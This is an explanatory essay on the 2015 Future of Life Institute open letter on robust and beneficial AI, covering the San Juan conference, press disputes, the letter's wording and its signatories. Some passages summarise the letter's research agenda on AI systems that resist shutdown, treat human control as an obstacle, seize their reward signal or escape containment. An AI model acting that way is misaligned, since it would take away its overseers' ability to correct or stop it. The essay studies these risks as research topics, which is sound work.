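# What the signatures on the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI showed about researchers' beliefs

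## The letter, the conference behind it and the dispute over what AI experts thought

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the short open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* on 11 January 2015. The signers called for more research on how to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and attached a longer document with examples of such research. They included the three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014; the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI); the heads of several corporate laboratories; and, eventually, thousands of other people.

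Because the letter was about safe AI and had famous signatories, people soon took the signatures as evidence that experts thought AI might one day cause a catastrophe. But the letter does not use the word "catastrophe", and within weeks of its release a magazine writer used interviews with four signatories to argue the opposite.

### What there was to worry about

People in this debate use "catastrophic risk" to mean the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a loss about as large and permanent, mainly because humans lose control of it. The scenarios usually involve a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody had anything close to one in 2015.

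The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, argued in the 1960s that such a machine might arrive quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing them. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the blogger Scott Alexander quoted his argument in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group in Berkeley, used the term to mean human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

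The argument that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe needs a further premise about goals, which FLI illustrated with city traffic in its *AI FAQ* (2015). Someone told to reduce congestion in San Francisco at all costs could retime the traffic lights, which would help a bit. Closing every bridge from five to ten in the morning would help more and would satisfy the instruction, but it would defeat the reason anyone cares about congestion. FLI added that a system pursuing a badly specified goal might also treat people's attempts to control it as obstacles. An engineer can switch off ordinary software and rewrite its goal, but that may not work with a machine cleverer than the engineer.

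A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. An engineer can worry about badly specified goals in trading software but consider the intelligence explosion a fantasy, while someone else can expect superintelligence within decades but assume it will be easy to control. "Worried about AI" could therefore mean quite different things in 2015, which is partly why people disagreed so easily about who was worried.

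### Four days in San Juan

FLI was founded in 2014 and relied on volunteers. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. FLI described its purpose as mitigating "existential risks facing humanity" (threats to the survival or long-term future of the species), a phrase that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). Anyone who looked up the letter's publisher would have found that mission, which presumably encouraged people to read the letter as a statement about extinction.

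FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers' own record is the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Eleven people sat on the scientific organising committee, and nine of them came from AI:

- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind;
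- Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft;
- the professors Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Bart Selman (Cornell), Francesca Rossi (Padua) and Murray Shanahan (Imperial College London).

Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson made up the rest. FLI, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge provided money and organisational help. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, so the three sponsors were not very independent of one another.

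The organisers wanted candour, so they kept journalists out and forbade participants to pass on anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Researchers who feared looking silly may well have spoken more freely as a result. Many speakers later posted their talks, as Galef (2015) told FLI's subscribers in *January 2015 Newsletter*, but the panel discussions and the breakout sessions on the beach left no comparable public record. To outsiders, the letter was the most visible result of the meeting.

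After a morning of overview talks, the participants spent Saturday afternoon on jobs and the economy, with speakers including Andrew McAfee of MIT and Michael Osborne of Oxford. Sunday morning covered how and when anyone might create human-level AI. The organisers asked speakers to leave questions about machine goals and ethics for the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its speakers were Selman, Tallinn, Elon Musk (of the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla) and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Legg and Shanahan joined the panel, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would be lethal unless its makers took great care. Monday morning covered law and ethics. The organisers noted that self-driving cars might halve the 32,000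 annual deaths on American roads, but that the manufacturers would then get 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

One of the conference's four main sessions dealt with superintelligence and its dangers, and another with the path to human-level AI. A labour economist or a liability lawyer could have found the weekend in San Juan useful without having an opinion on either subject. About eighty people appear in the group photograph, including Google's general counsel and several MIRI staff.

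FLI later reported in its FAQ that most of the AI researchers at the meeting put the odds of machines matching humans in all cognitive tasks this century above 50%. It didn't explain how it had collected those answers or from how many people. The answers also concern only when such machines might arrive, not how dangerous they would be.

### The letter and Musk's ten million dollars

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first drafts of both the letter and the attached priorities document, according to the institute's account of the conference. In its FAQ, FLI credited its founders and Russell "in collaboration with the AI research community". The two accounts are compatible if the three drafted and others commented. At the end of 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published the priorities document in *AI Magazine* as *Research Priorities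 for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

All three drafters belonged to or advised organisations that existed largely to address catastrophic or existential risk (Russell sat on the advisory boards of FLI and CSER). These ties are some evidence of what the drafters believed, but much weaker evidence of the beliefs of a computer-vision professor who received the text by email and thought it sensible.

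The letter was public by 11 January 2015, so the date now on FLI's own page for it, 28 October 2015, can't be right. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for FLI on 11 January, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) has the same date and puts the number of signers at over 70. FLI's page about the January conference also has an October date, so the most likely explanation is that somebody rebuilt the website that autumn.

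On 15 January, four days after the release, Musk gave FLI 10 million dollars for a worldwide programme of research grants. In FLI's announcement, carried on the robotics site Robohub in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them and was giving the money for that reason. This is an early and very public example of someone citing the signatures as expert opinion, though Musk already had strong views on the subject. He had spoken in the intelligence-explosion session and signed the letter himself, and the previous October he had likened AI to "summoning the demon", a remark repeated in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

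Musk's donation was very large for the small field of AI safety. It equalled roughly five years of the combined budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which each had about 1 million dollars a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). FLI planned to spend about 6 million of the donation in a first round. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. Some grants funded work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and others funded work on wages, autonomous weapons or getting AI systems to explain their decisions to people. This was much the same mix of topics that participants had discussed in San Juan.

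FLI's stated position was much more tentative than the headlines about killer robots. Its FAQ said nobody yet knew whether AI over the coming decades would resemble the internet, with vast benefits and fairly small risks, or nuclear technology, with enormous risks. FLI suspected that both the benefits and the risks would be huge in the long run, and it said the open letter represented its general position well. Somebody who signed in full agreement with the organisers would therefore have been endorsing research under uncertainty without predicting disaster.

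### "Genuine A.I. researchers"

The best-known people voicing alarm about AI in the winter of 2014–15 did not work on it. Musk ran companies that built cars and rockets, and Stephen Hawking was a cosmologist. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them at the end of January. He wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be a good thing, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

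Popular Science responded within days with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Its writer asked four people about superintelligence: Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who had founded the AI company Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. He said he had chosen them for their research records, not for any opinions they had published. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" are "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". A few lines later he softened this, writing that some of these scientists were pondering the question, though they gave it low priority, and that panic differed from caution only by degree.

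Other outlets ran the same contrast. VentureBeat's *Bill Gates says humanity should fear robots, Microsoft's research chief disagrees* set Gates against Horvitz, who had recently dismissed doomsday scenarios as "science fiction". In March, *Fortune* published *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). Alexander thought the charge was false and complained that the standard kept changing. When he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in it. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates did, people asked for real experts in the field. He also objected that journalists kept quoting the same few researchers.

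The charge was right that the famous worriers were outsiders to AI research. It also held that insiders were unworried, but these articles based that claim about a whole profession on a handful of interviews. The letter's much longer list of signatories seemed to be evidence against it. But George, Phoenix, LeCun, Bengio and Horvitz, whom journalists had presented as calm insiders, were all among the letter's prominent signatories.

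### Why a charity evaluator cared

This was entertainment for most newspaper readers, but it mattered to effective altruists when deciding where to donate. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the organisation, which later renamed itself MIRI. Most of his long post concerned MIRI's arguments. He thought, for instance, that future AI might work as a tool, much as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driving to the user, and that MIRI had neglected this safer option. He also held the "lack of impressive endorsements" against MIRI. He reasoned that a group that makes claims of such enormous importance and argues them well should be able to persuade some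 impressive people to say so publicly.

He later set out the logic more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. At the time he had assumed that an important topic will usually have a community of experts attached to it. If those experts ignore an alarming argument, they probably know what is wrong with it and can't be bothered to explain. The silence of computer scientists therefore counted heavily against MIRI, even though Karnofsky could only guess at their reasons. (His guess was the distinction between tools and agents.)

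After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI, he began to take seriously a rival explanation, that perhaps the researchers had no rebuttal. They might never have thought much about the matter, or they might have kept quiet for fear of looking unserious to colleagues. If so, their silence revealed little, and a funder who waited for experts to speak up could wait a very long time.

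By then Karnofsky was also leading the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell and made grants in riskier areas. Its staff had begun looking into AI in 2014, but paused when they heard about the San Juan conference so they could send two representatives. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and cited the letter as a sign of what "a wide variety of people with relevant expertise" thought. It then added $1,186,000 to the grants that FLI was paying out of Musk's gift. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why. The following year, Open Philanthropy announced in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that AI would be a major priority.

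Karnofsky drew a narrower conclusion from the letter than this sequence might suggest. In 2016 he described it as "broad in its statements" and wrote that he had never read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's book. The letter, the reception of the book and the reports from San Juan had together convinced him that AI researchers had no devastating rebuttal that they had left unspoken. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, went further and concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. A funder can act on that conclusion without believing that any signer was deeply worried about extinction.

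Most people who cited the letter had no representatives at the San Juan conference and no private conversations with researchers to rely on. They had only the letter's text and its list of signatories, some of whom journalists were citing in support of the other side. What did a signature show about the signer's beliefs?

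## What the wording commits a signer to

The letter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, has four paragraphs and fewer than 500 words, and the last paragraph is a single sentence. The priorities document is many times longer and far more specific. People who argued about the signatures often treated the two as one document, so it helps to read them separately before asking whether signing the letter meant endorsing the priorities document.

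### The letter

The letter opens with a brief history of AI, and few researchers in the field would have disputed much of it. The drafters wrote that for the past twenty years or so, researchers had mostly tried to build intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act in some environment. They used "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, without measuring it against human ability. They credited shared statistical methods, data and computing power with recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, legged locomotion and a few other tasks.

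In the second paragraph, the drafters wrote that once a technique moves from the laboratory to commercial use, even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment in research. They reported "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its impact on society would probably grow. They thought the benefits might include eradicating disease and poverty, so they considered it important to study how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". "Pitfalls" is the letter's only word for things going wrong, and the drafters didn't explain what the pitfalls were.

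In the third paragraph, the signers recommend more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Until then, AI researchers had concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". The attached priorities document "gives many examples" of suitable research, in fields from economics, law and philosophy to computer security.

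The signers state in the letter's closing sentence that they believe research on making AI robust and beneficial is "both important and timely", and that there are concrete lines of research people can pursue today.

People with very different worries could agree that AI systems must do what we want. Someone at MIRI saw getting a superintelligence to do what people want as the whole problem, and thought failure might cause human extinction, while to someone who built speech recognisers, the statement described what any customer expects of software. The drafters didn't choose between these readings, and signers didn't have to either.

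The signers called for research "not only on making AI more capable" but also on benefiting society, so they assumed that work on capability would continue. They did not ask anyone to slow down. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence, human-level AI or loss of control, and it gives no probabilities or dates for future events.

News coverage could easily have misled readers about what the signers had agreed to. The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was wrong, since nobody had pledged to rein in anything. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), published the day after the letter, listed weapons that might kill indiscriminately, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control among the "concerns raised in the letter", but all three come from the attachment.

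Cecilia Tilli, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who signed the letter, slightly overstated it when she summarized it as three claims for Slate in March 2015. She wrote that AI researchers were trying to build systems that act "at (or above) human level" and that AI could be "extremely damaging". Neither phrase is in the letter, and both are stronger than anything in it.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) read the letter more closely, called it "a pretty bloodless affair" and found only a couple of sentences even faintly ominous. That was a fair description of the text. But when Musk announced his donation, the writer added a note admitting to having underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, so even a careful reader of the letter could misjudge the people who published it.

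### The priorities document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the attachment into short-term and long-term priorities. In the Future of Life Institute's version of 23 January 2015, the short-term part takes up nearly four pages and the long-term part nearly three.

The short-term part begins with economics. The drafters wanted better forecasts of which jobs machines would take over first, and research on how governments should respond. They pointed out that some groups have lived comfortably without needing to work, from aristocrats in antiquity to many citizens of Qatar today, and asked what determines whether such groups flourish. They then turned to law and ethics, asking among other things whether anybody could define "autonomy" precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and then enforce the ban.

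The rest of the short-term part is computer science, under four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. The drafters put it as the question "Did I build the system right?" Their example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) whose developers had checked it mathematically against such a specification. An AI system such as a robot is harder to verify because it works in surroundings that its designer only partly understands. The designer can prove only that "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ".

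A machine can pass that test and still behave badly, which is the problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, or the requirements ψ may be wrong. The drafters borrowed an example of the second mistake from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up. The robot meets its requirement, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof will catch this sort of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

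Security means stopping unauthorised people from manipulating a system, and the drafters suggested using machine learning to detect intruders. Control concerns what people can do once a system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The example is the moment when a self-driving car returns control to its human driver.

All of this could interest someone who thinks machines will never match human intelligence. The long-term part has the same four headings, but it concerns systems that would "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". The drafters asked how anyone could verify a system that keeps rewriting itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that another system of similar power reasons correctly without becoming inconsistent.

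The other long-term topics are much closer to what people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute worried about:

- **Value alignment.** A powerful system that acts across many areas of life would need goals that match human preferences, and writing those preferences down may be impossible in practice. The drafters imagined trying to turn an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. Even a literal translation would work badly, since lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do.
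- **Reward manipulation.** In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable system might take control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. The vacuum cleaner shows the same mistake in a much less capable machine.
- **Containment.** If nobody has solved the problems of validity and control, it may help to run a system inside a restricted "container". The drafters thought this might prove very difficult in general.
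- **Resistance to shutdown.** A system might treat being switched off as one more obstacle to its task. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible". For similar reasons, a system with almost any goal might find it useful to acquire resources.
- **Intelligence explosion.** The drafters suggested theoretical and forecasting work on superintelligence, which could "extend or critique" what groups such as MIRI had begun.

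Because the wording is "extend or critique", a researcher who thought MIRI's ideas were nonsense and wanted to show why would also have been doing work on the list.

Even in this part the language is mild. The drafters wrote of "undesired consequences" and of failures with higher costs, and the words "extinction" and "catastrophe" do not appear in the body of the document. The strongest phrase is in a passage the drafters quoted from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, about superintelligent systems that "would threaten humanity". The next sentence of the quotation is a question: "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?"

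### The insurance argument

The drafters must have expected some readers to balk at the long-term part, because they opened it with a short argument for doing the research anyway. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI researchers are trying to build systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Success would have a major impact on society.
2. Estimates of the chance of success in the foreseeable future vary widely, but few people would claim with great confidence that it is negligible.
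3. A non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment, in the same way that a small chance of a house fire justifies buying home insurance.
4. So some additional research is worth doing now.

The drafters supported the second step with two examples of overconfident experts. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". In the version they published at the end of the year, the drafters added that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

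These examples are rather one-sided, because AI also has a history of over-optimistic predictions. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that AI scientists openly described progress as somewhat disappointing given their earlier hopes. Still, the argument doesn't depend on fast progress, only on enough doubt about the sceptical forecasts to keep the probability above negligible. A history of over-optimism doesn't reduce that probability to zero.

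The insurance comparison skips some steps. A homeowner insures against a fire, which is a loss. The probability in the drafters' argument is the probability that AI researchers succeed, which might turn out wonderfully. To justify safety research, a person also needs some chance that success would go badly without it, and some chance that the research would help. (A homeowner can at least count on the insurer to pay.)

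With the missing steps put back, research that costs C is worth funding if

p × q × r × L > C

where p is the probability that researchers build such AI, q is the probability that it then goes badly without the extra research, r is the share of that danger the research would remove, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a sceptical professor puts p and q at 10 percent each, and so thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the disaster won't happen. Suppose the professor also thinks the research would remove only a hundredth of the danger. Multiplying p, q and that hundredth gives one in ten thousand, so a programme costing 10 million dollars, the size of Musk's gift, would be worthwhile if the loss exceeded 100 billion dollars. A bad enough failure of the financial system could cost that much, so the professor doesn't need to have extinction in mind.

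Because so many people can accept this argument, it is a good one for funding research, but accepting it shows little about how worried someone is. "Non-negligible" could mean many different probabilities, and the drafters asked only for a "modest" investment.

### What the AAAI panel had concluded

The letter's drafters named the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures as a precedent. AAAI's president had convened it in 2008 so that leading AI researchers could discuss the effects of their work on society. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. One subgroup considered popular fears about the long-term future, while the others took up shorter-term problems and questions of ethics and law. The chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, were later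 among the first to sign the 2015 letter.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted the panel's report near the end of the long-term part: "There was overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The quotation also includes the panel's "shared sense" that research on understanding and verifying complex systems would nevertheless be valuable.

In the full sentence from the original report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was also sceptical of a "coming singularity" and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The drafters may have cut those words to save space, but the omission matters because loss of control is the main danger in their long-term agenda. They also left out the group's advice that came next, which was to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were on the whole comfortable.

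Even the shortened quotation shows that a panel of experts could doubt the intelligence explosion and still want more research. The full passage shows the same about loss of control. The panel met six years before the letter, and its members may have changed their minds by then. But someone who still agreed with all of its findings in 2015 could have signed the letter without contradiction and accepted nearly everything in the attachment.

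### Five claims

It is useful to separate five claims that people might take a signature to support:

1. Research on making AI do what we want is worthwhile now.
2. There is a non-negligible probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future.
3. Such AI could be catastrophic, and this possibility merits some research now.
4. The probability of catastrophe is substantial, say 5 percent or more.
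5. Reducing that probability should be a top priority.

The claims get stronger later in the list, but someone can accept a later claim without accepting all the earlier ones. One person might put the probability of extinction at 1 percent and still make preventing it a top priority, because so much would be lost. Another might put the probability at 10 percent and think that nobody can do anything useful about it yet.

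If a signature endorsed only the letter, it supported the first claim and none of the others. The signers said that the research was important and timely. The letter also described steady progress and growing social impact, but these are compatible with human-level AI arriving in thirty years, in five hundred years or never. The "pitfalls" it mentioned could be crashed cars, biased loan decisions or unemployment. "Timely" doesn't mean "more urgent than other problems", and the letter doesn't compare the research with anything else a society might spend money on.

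The attachment adds most to the second claim. The drafters wrote only that few people would confidently call the probability of success negligible, but anyone who lacks that confidence is nearly committed to calling it non-negligible. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI is almost certainly centuries away, but sees a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the probability of success in the foreseeable future would be 20 percent in that case, the researcher's overall probability is at least 2 percent. Most people would call that non-negligible, especially if they insure their homes against unlikely losses.

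The attachment also gives some support to the third claim. It proposes studying how to contain dangerous systems and why machines might resist being switched off, which would have little point if no harm could result. It is less clear about whether that harm could be catastrophic, because the drafters raised the possibility only in a quoted question. A signer could have supported the long-term research while expecting nothing worse than expensive accidents. So endorsing the attachment means accepting that loss of control deserves some study, and perhaps that it might be catastrophic.

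The text does not support a probability of catastrophe of 5 percent or more. It gives no estimate of that probability, and the only experts whose collective opinion the drafters quoted were sceptical of the best-known route to catastrophe. In October 2015, Horvitz and AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, who had both signed the letter, showed how someone could hold the third claim without the fourth. They wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that computer scientists must continue to investigate possible loss of control even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". The quoted words appear in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*.

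Signing also didn't commit anyone to the view that the long-term research was a top priority. *Research Priorities* asks for a modest investment and lists that research alongside minimum-wage laws, privacy and better measures of GDP. Despite its title, it doesn't rank them.

### Did signing the letter endorse the attachment?

Whether the letter includes its attachment affects only the second and third claims, since neither text supports the last two. There is a reasonable case that it does. The two texts share a title, and the letter's third paragraph refers readers to the attachment. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafters published a version of the attachment at the end of 2015, they described it as the basis for a letter that had collected over 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". FLI also treated the two texts as one in its October 2015 FAQ.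 It wrote that the letter concerned both narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and general AI, and that research into superintelligence was "an important part of the open letter", which is true only if the letter includes its attachment.

But the organisers gave these descriptions after people had signed. The sentence about 8,000 signatures is not in the 23 January version, so a signer can't have agreed to it in advance. The drafters were also still revising the document twelve days after the letter came out, so the earliest signers may have seen a different text from later ones. By the end of the year they had written a new conclusion, in which they rejected the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

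In the letter, the signers recommended a kind of research and said that the attachment "gives many examples" of it. A person could sign that without approving of every example. The attachment covers basic income, the law of drones, the security of operating systems and the limits of formal proof, and hardly anyone would have had an informed opinion on all of these. Even the published paper describes its contents in a footnote as "examples of the type of research advocated by the Open Letter", which is a much weaker claim than its sentence about signatures a few lines away.

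The first announcements fit this narrower reading. Galef told the Future of Life Institute's readers on 11 January that the signers were arguing for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. On the same day, CSER described the letter as a call for more research. *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter on page 3, among the letters to the editor, and printed the priorities document separately on page 105.

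The narrower reading is the better one, but the attachment is still relevant. A careful professor would probably have glanced at a document before signing a letter that recommended it, and the section on superintelligence was not hidden. Anyone who found the topic disreputable could have declined to sign. A signature is therefore some evidence that the signer didn't mind appearing next to research on superintelligence. Many researchers might not have been willing to do that a few years earlier, but it falls well short of believing that superintelligence was coming or would be dangerous.

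The evidence is stronger for people who helped with the document. In the January version, the drafters thanked 17 people by name for feedback, including Hassabis, Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Rossi and Dileep George of Vicarious. These people had presumably read at least part of the attachment, and they still signed the letter. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at Toronto and Google, are not on the list, though the drafters also thanked "many others". The drafters didn't record who had commented on what, so a name on the list is hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo, for example, may have commented only on jobs and liability, and not on machines that resist being switched off.

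## Who signed and whom they represent

The letter had a little over 70 signatures on the day FLI released it. CSER described the signers that day as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". That description was too narrow, because CSER also named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among them. The number of signatures grew about a hundredfold within the year, and most of the new signers were not well known.

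### How many people signed

*Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, in the trade publication CIO, reported more than 1,000 signers within days. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* reported more than 4,000 as of 18 January. The other totals come from organisations connected with the letter and from *AI Magazine*, which printed it.

| Date | Signatures | Where the figure appears |
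|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| Mid-January 2015 | more than 1,000 | CIO |
| 18 January 2015 | more than 4,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Early 2015 | more than 5,000 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Winter 2015 | nearly 7,000 | Future of Life Institute letter, as printed in *AI Magazine* |
| February 2016 | over 8,000 | Future of Life Institute priorities document, as a paper |
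| 2026 | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute web page |

More than 4,000 people signed in the first week, and fewer than 3,000 more had signed by the time *AI Magazine* went to press many months later. Newspapers covered the letter and Musk announced his donation that same week, so many of the early signers had probably just read about it in the news. "Anyone can sign the letter," according to The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, which appeared when the total was still in the hundreds. A journalist at Gizmodo signed it and invited readers to add their names.

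The Future of Life Institute checks signatures through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a member of its vetting team (*AI Open Letter Signatories*, 2016). These checks can catch an invented name or a person who signs twice, but someone with a working email address who doesn't work in AI would pass them.

The editor of *AI Magazine* noted that the signers described themselves as computer scientists, engineers and statisticians, but also as journalists, students, teachers, artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The editor also mentioned "many AAAI Fellows" but gave no number. Claims that thousands of AI researchers signed therefore go beyond the evidence.

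FLI does not appear to have published a breakdown of the signers by profession. It did publish one for its next open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. A later count by the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, so researchers made up about 15 percent of the signers.

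If the January letter had the same proportion, about 1,000 of its first 7,000 signers were researchers. This is a rough guess, and the true number could easily be half or double that. Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh announced the weapons letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, which must have helped attract researchers, but the topic of killer robots also attracts the general public.

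### The 112 printed names

*AI Magazine* printed 112 of the names, which are much easier to study than the rest. The editor described them as the earliest signatories "in order and as they signed", but that order would be a strange coincidence. Russell and the president of AAAI come first, the three founders of DeepMind appear together, and so do most of the staff of MIRI and of the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists many of the same people in the same order on its own page, under "Prominent Signatories", along with Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, who isn't in the magazine. Somebody at FLI probably arranged the names by eminence and employer. The printed names are therefore a poor guide to the other 7,000 signers, but they do include the researchers whose opinions people were arguing about.

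The table below sorts the 112 by the description printed beside each name. Anyone described as working at or having founded MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER or FLI counts under existential-risk organisations. Everyone else is sorted by the first job or affiliation in their description, or by their known field if the description is too short to tell. The last column gives the number who also appear in FLI's records of the San Juan conference.

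| Group | Names | In the conference records |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 7 | 4 |
| Other companies and private laboratories | 23 | 7 |
| University AI and computer science | 37 | 19 |
| Existential-risk organisations | 19 | 18 |
| Economists, lawyers and philosophers | 9 | 8 |
| Investors, entrepreneurs and celebrities | 8 | 7 |
| Others | 9 | 4 |
| **Total** | **112** | **67** |

The "others" are mostly scientists from different fields, such as Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the geneticist George Church. Three of the 23 people from other companies did not do AI research. All three worked at Google, where one was "Chief History Officer", one ran social projects and one handled communications. Not counting these three, 64 of the 112, or 57 percent, were AI researchers in a fairly generous sense.

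Some of these placements are debatable. Geoffrey Hinton worked for both the University of Toronto and Google, and Oren Etzioni's Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit. Moving them between companies and universities doesn't change the figure of 64. The line between AI researchers and people from existential-risk organisations matters more. Daniel Dewey is in the existential-risk group although he had worked at Google and Intel. Nick Hay, a doctoral student of Russell's at Berkeley, is in the AI researcher group although he wanted to build systems that "robustly learn to share our values", a goal very close to MIRI's. But moving five such people would change the researchers' share by less than five percentage points.

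People from existential-risk organisations made up 17 percent of the signatories, far more than their share of the people working on AI. This is natural because these groups helped to organise the letter, but it means the signatories included a higher proportion of worried people than a typical AI department did.

The researchers were also atypical of their field in other ways. Only four of the 37 in universities were graduate students, and most of the rest were professors. Google, including DeepMind, employed 15 of the 112 (counting Hinton), compared with two each for Microsoft and IBM and one for Facebook. No printed affiliation is in Asia, Africa or South America. Because the 112 were mostly senior people at Western institutions, their signatures are weak evidence of what junior researchers elsewhere thought.

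### Who had been to San Juan

The participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), contains 77 short biographies. It includes 65 of the 112 signers whose names were printed. The caption of the group photograph names two more, JB Straubel of Tesla and the writer Sam Harris. The other 45 appear in neither place.

In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone had signed". Conn was writing for the organisers and meant this as a success, but it is also a reason to be careful about treating the signatures as evidence of belief. A researcher who had just spent a long weekend on the subject might have signed because the talks were convincing, or because colleagues were signing and it would have been awkward to refuse, and the list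 does not show which.

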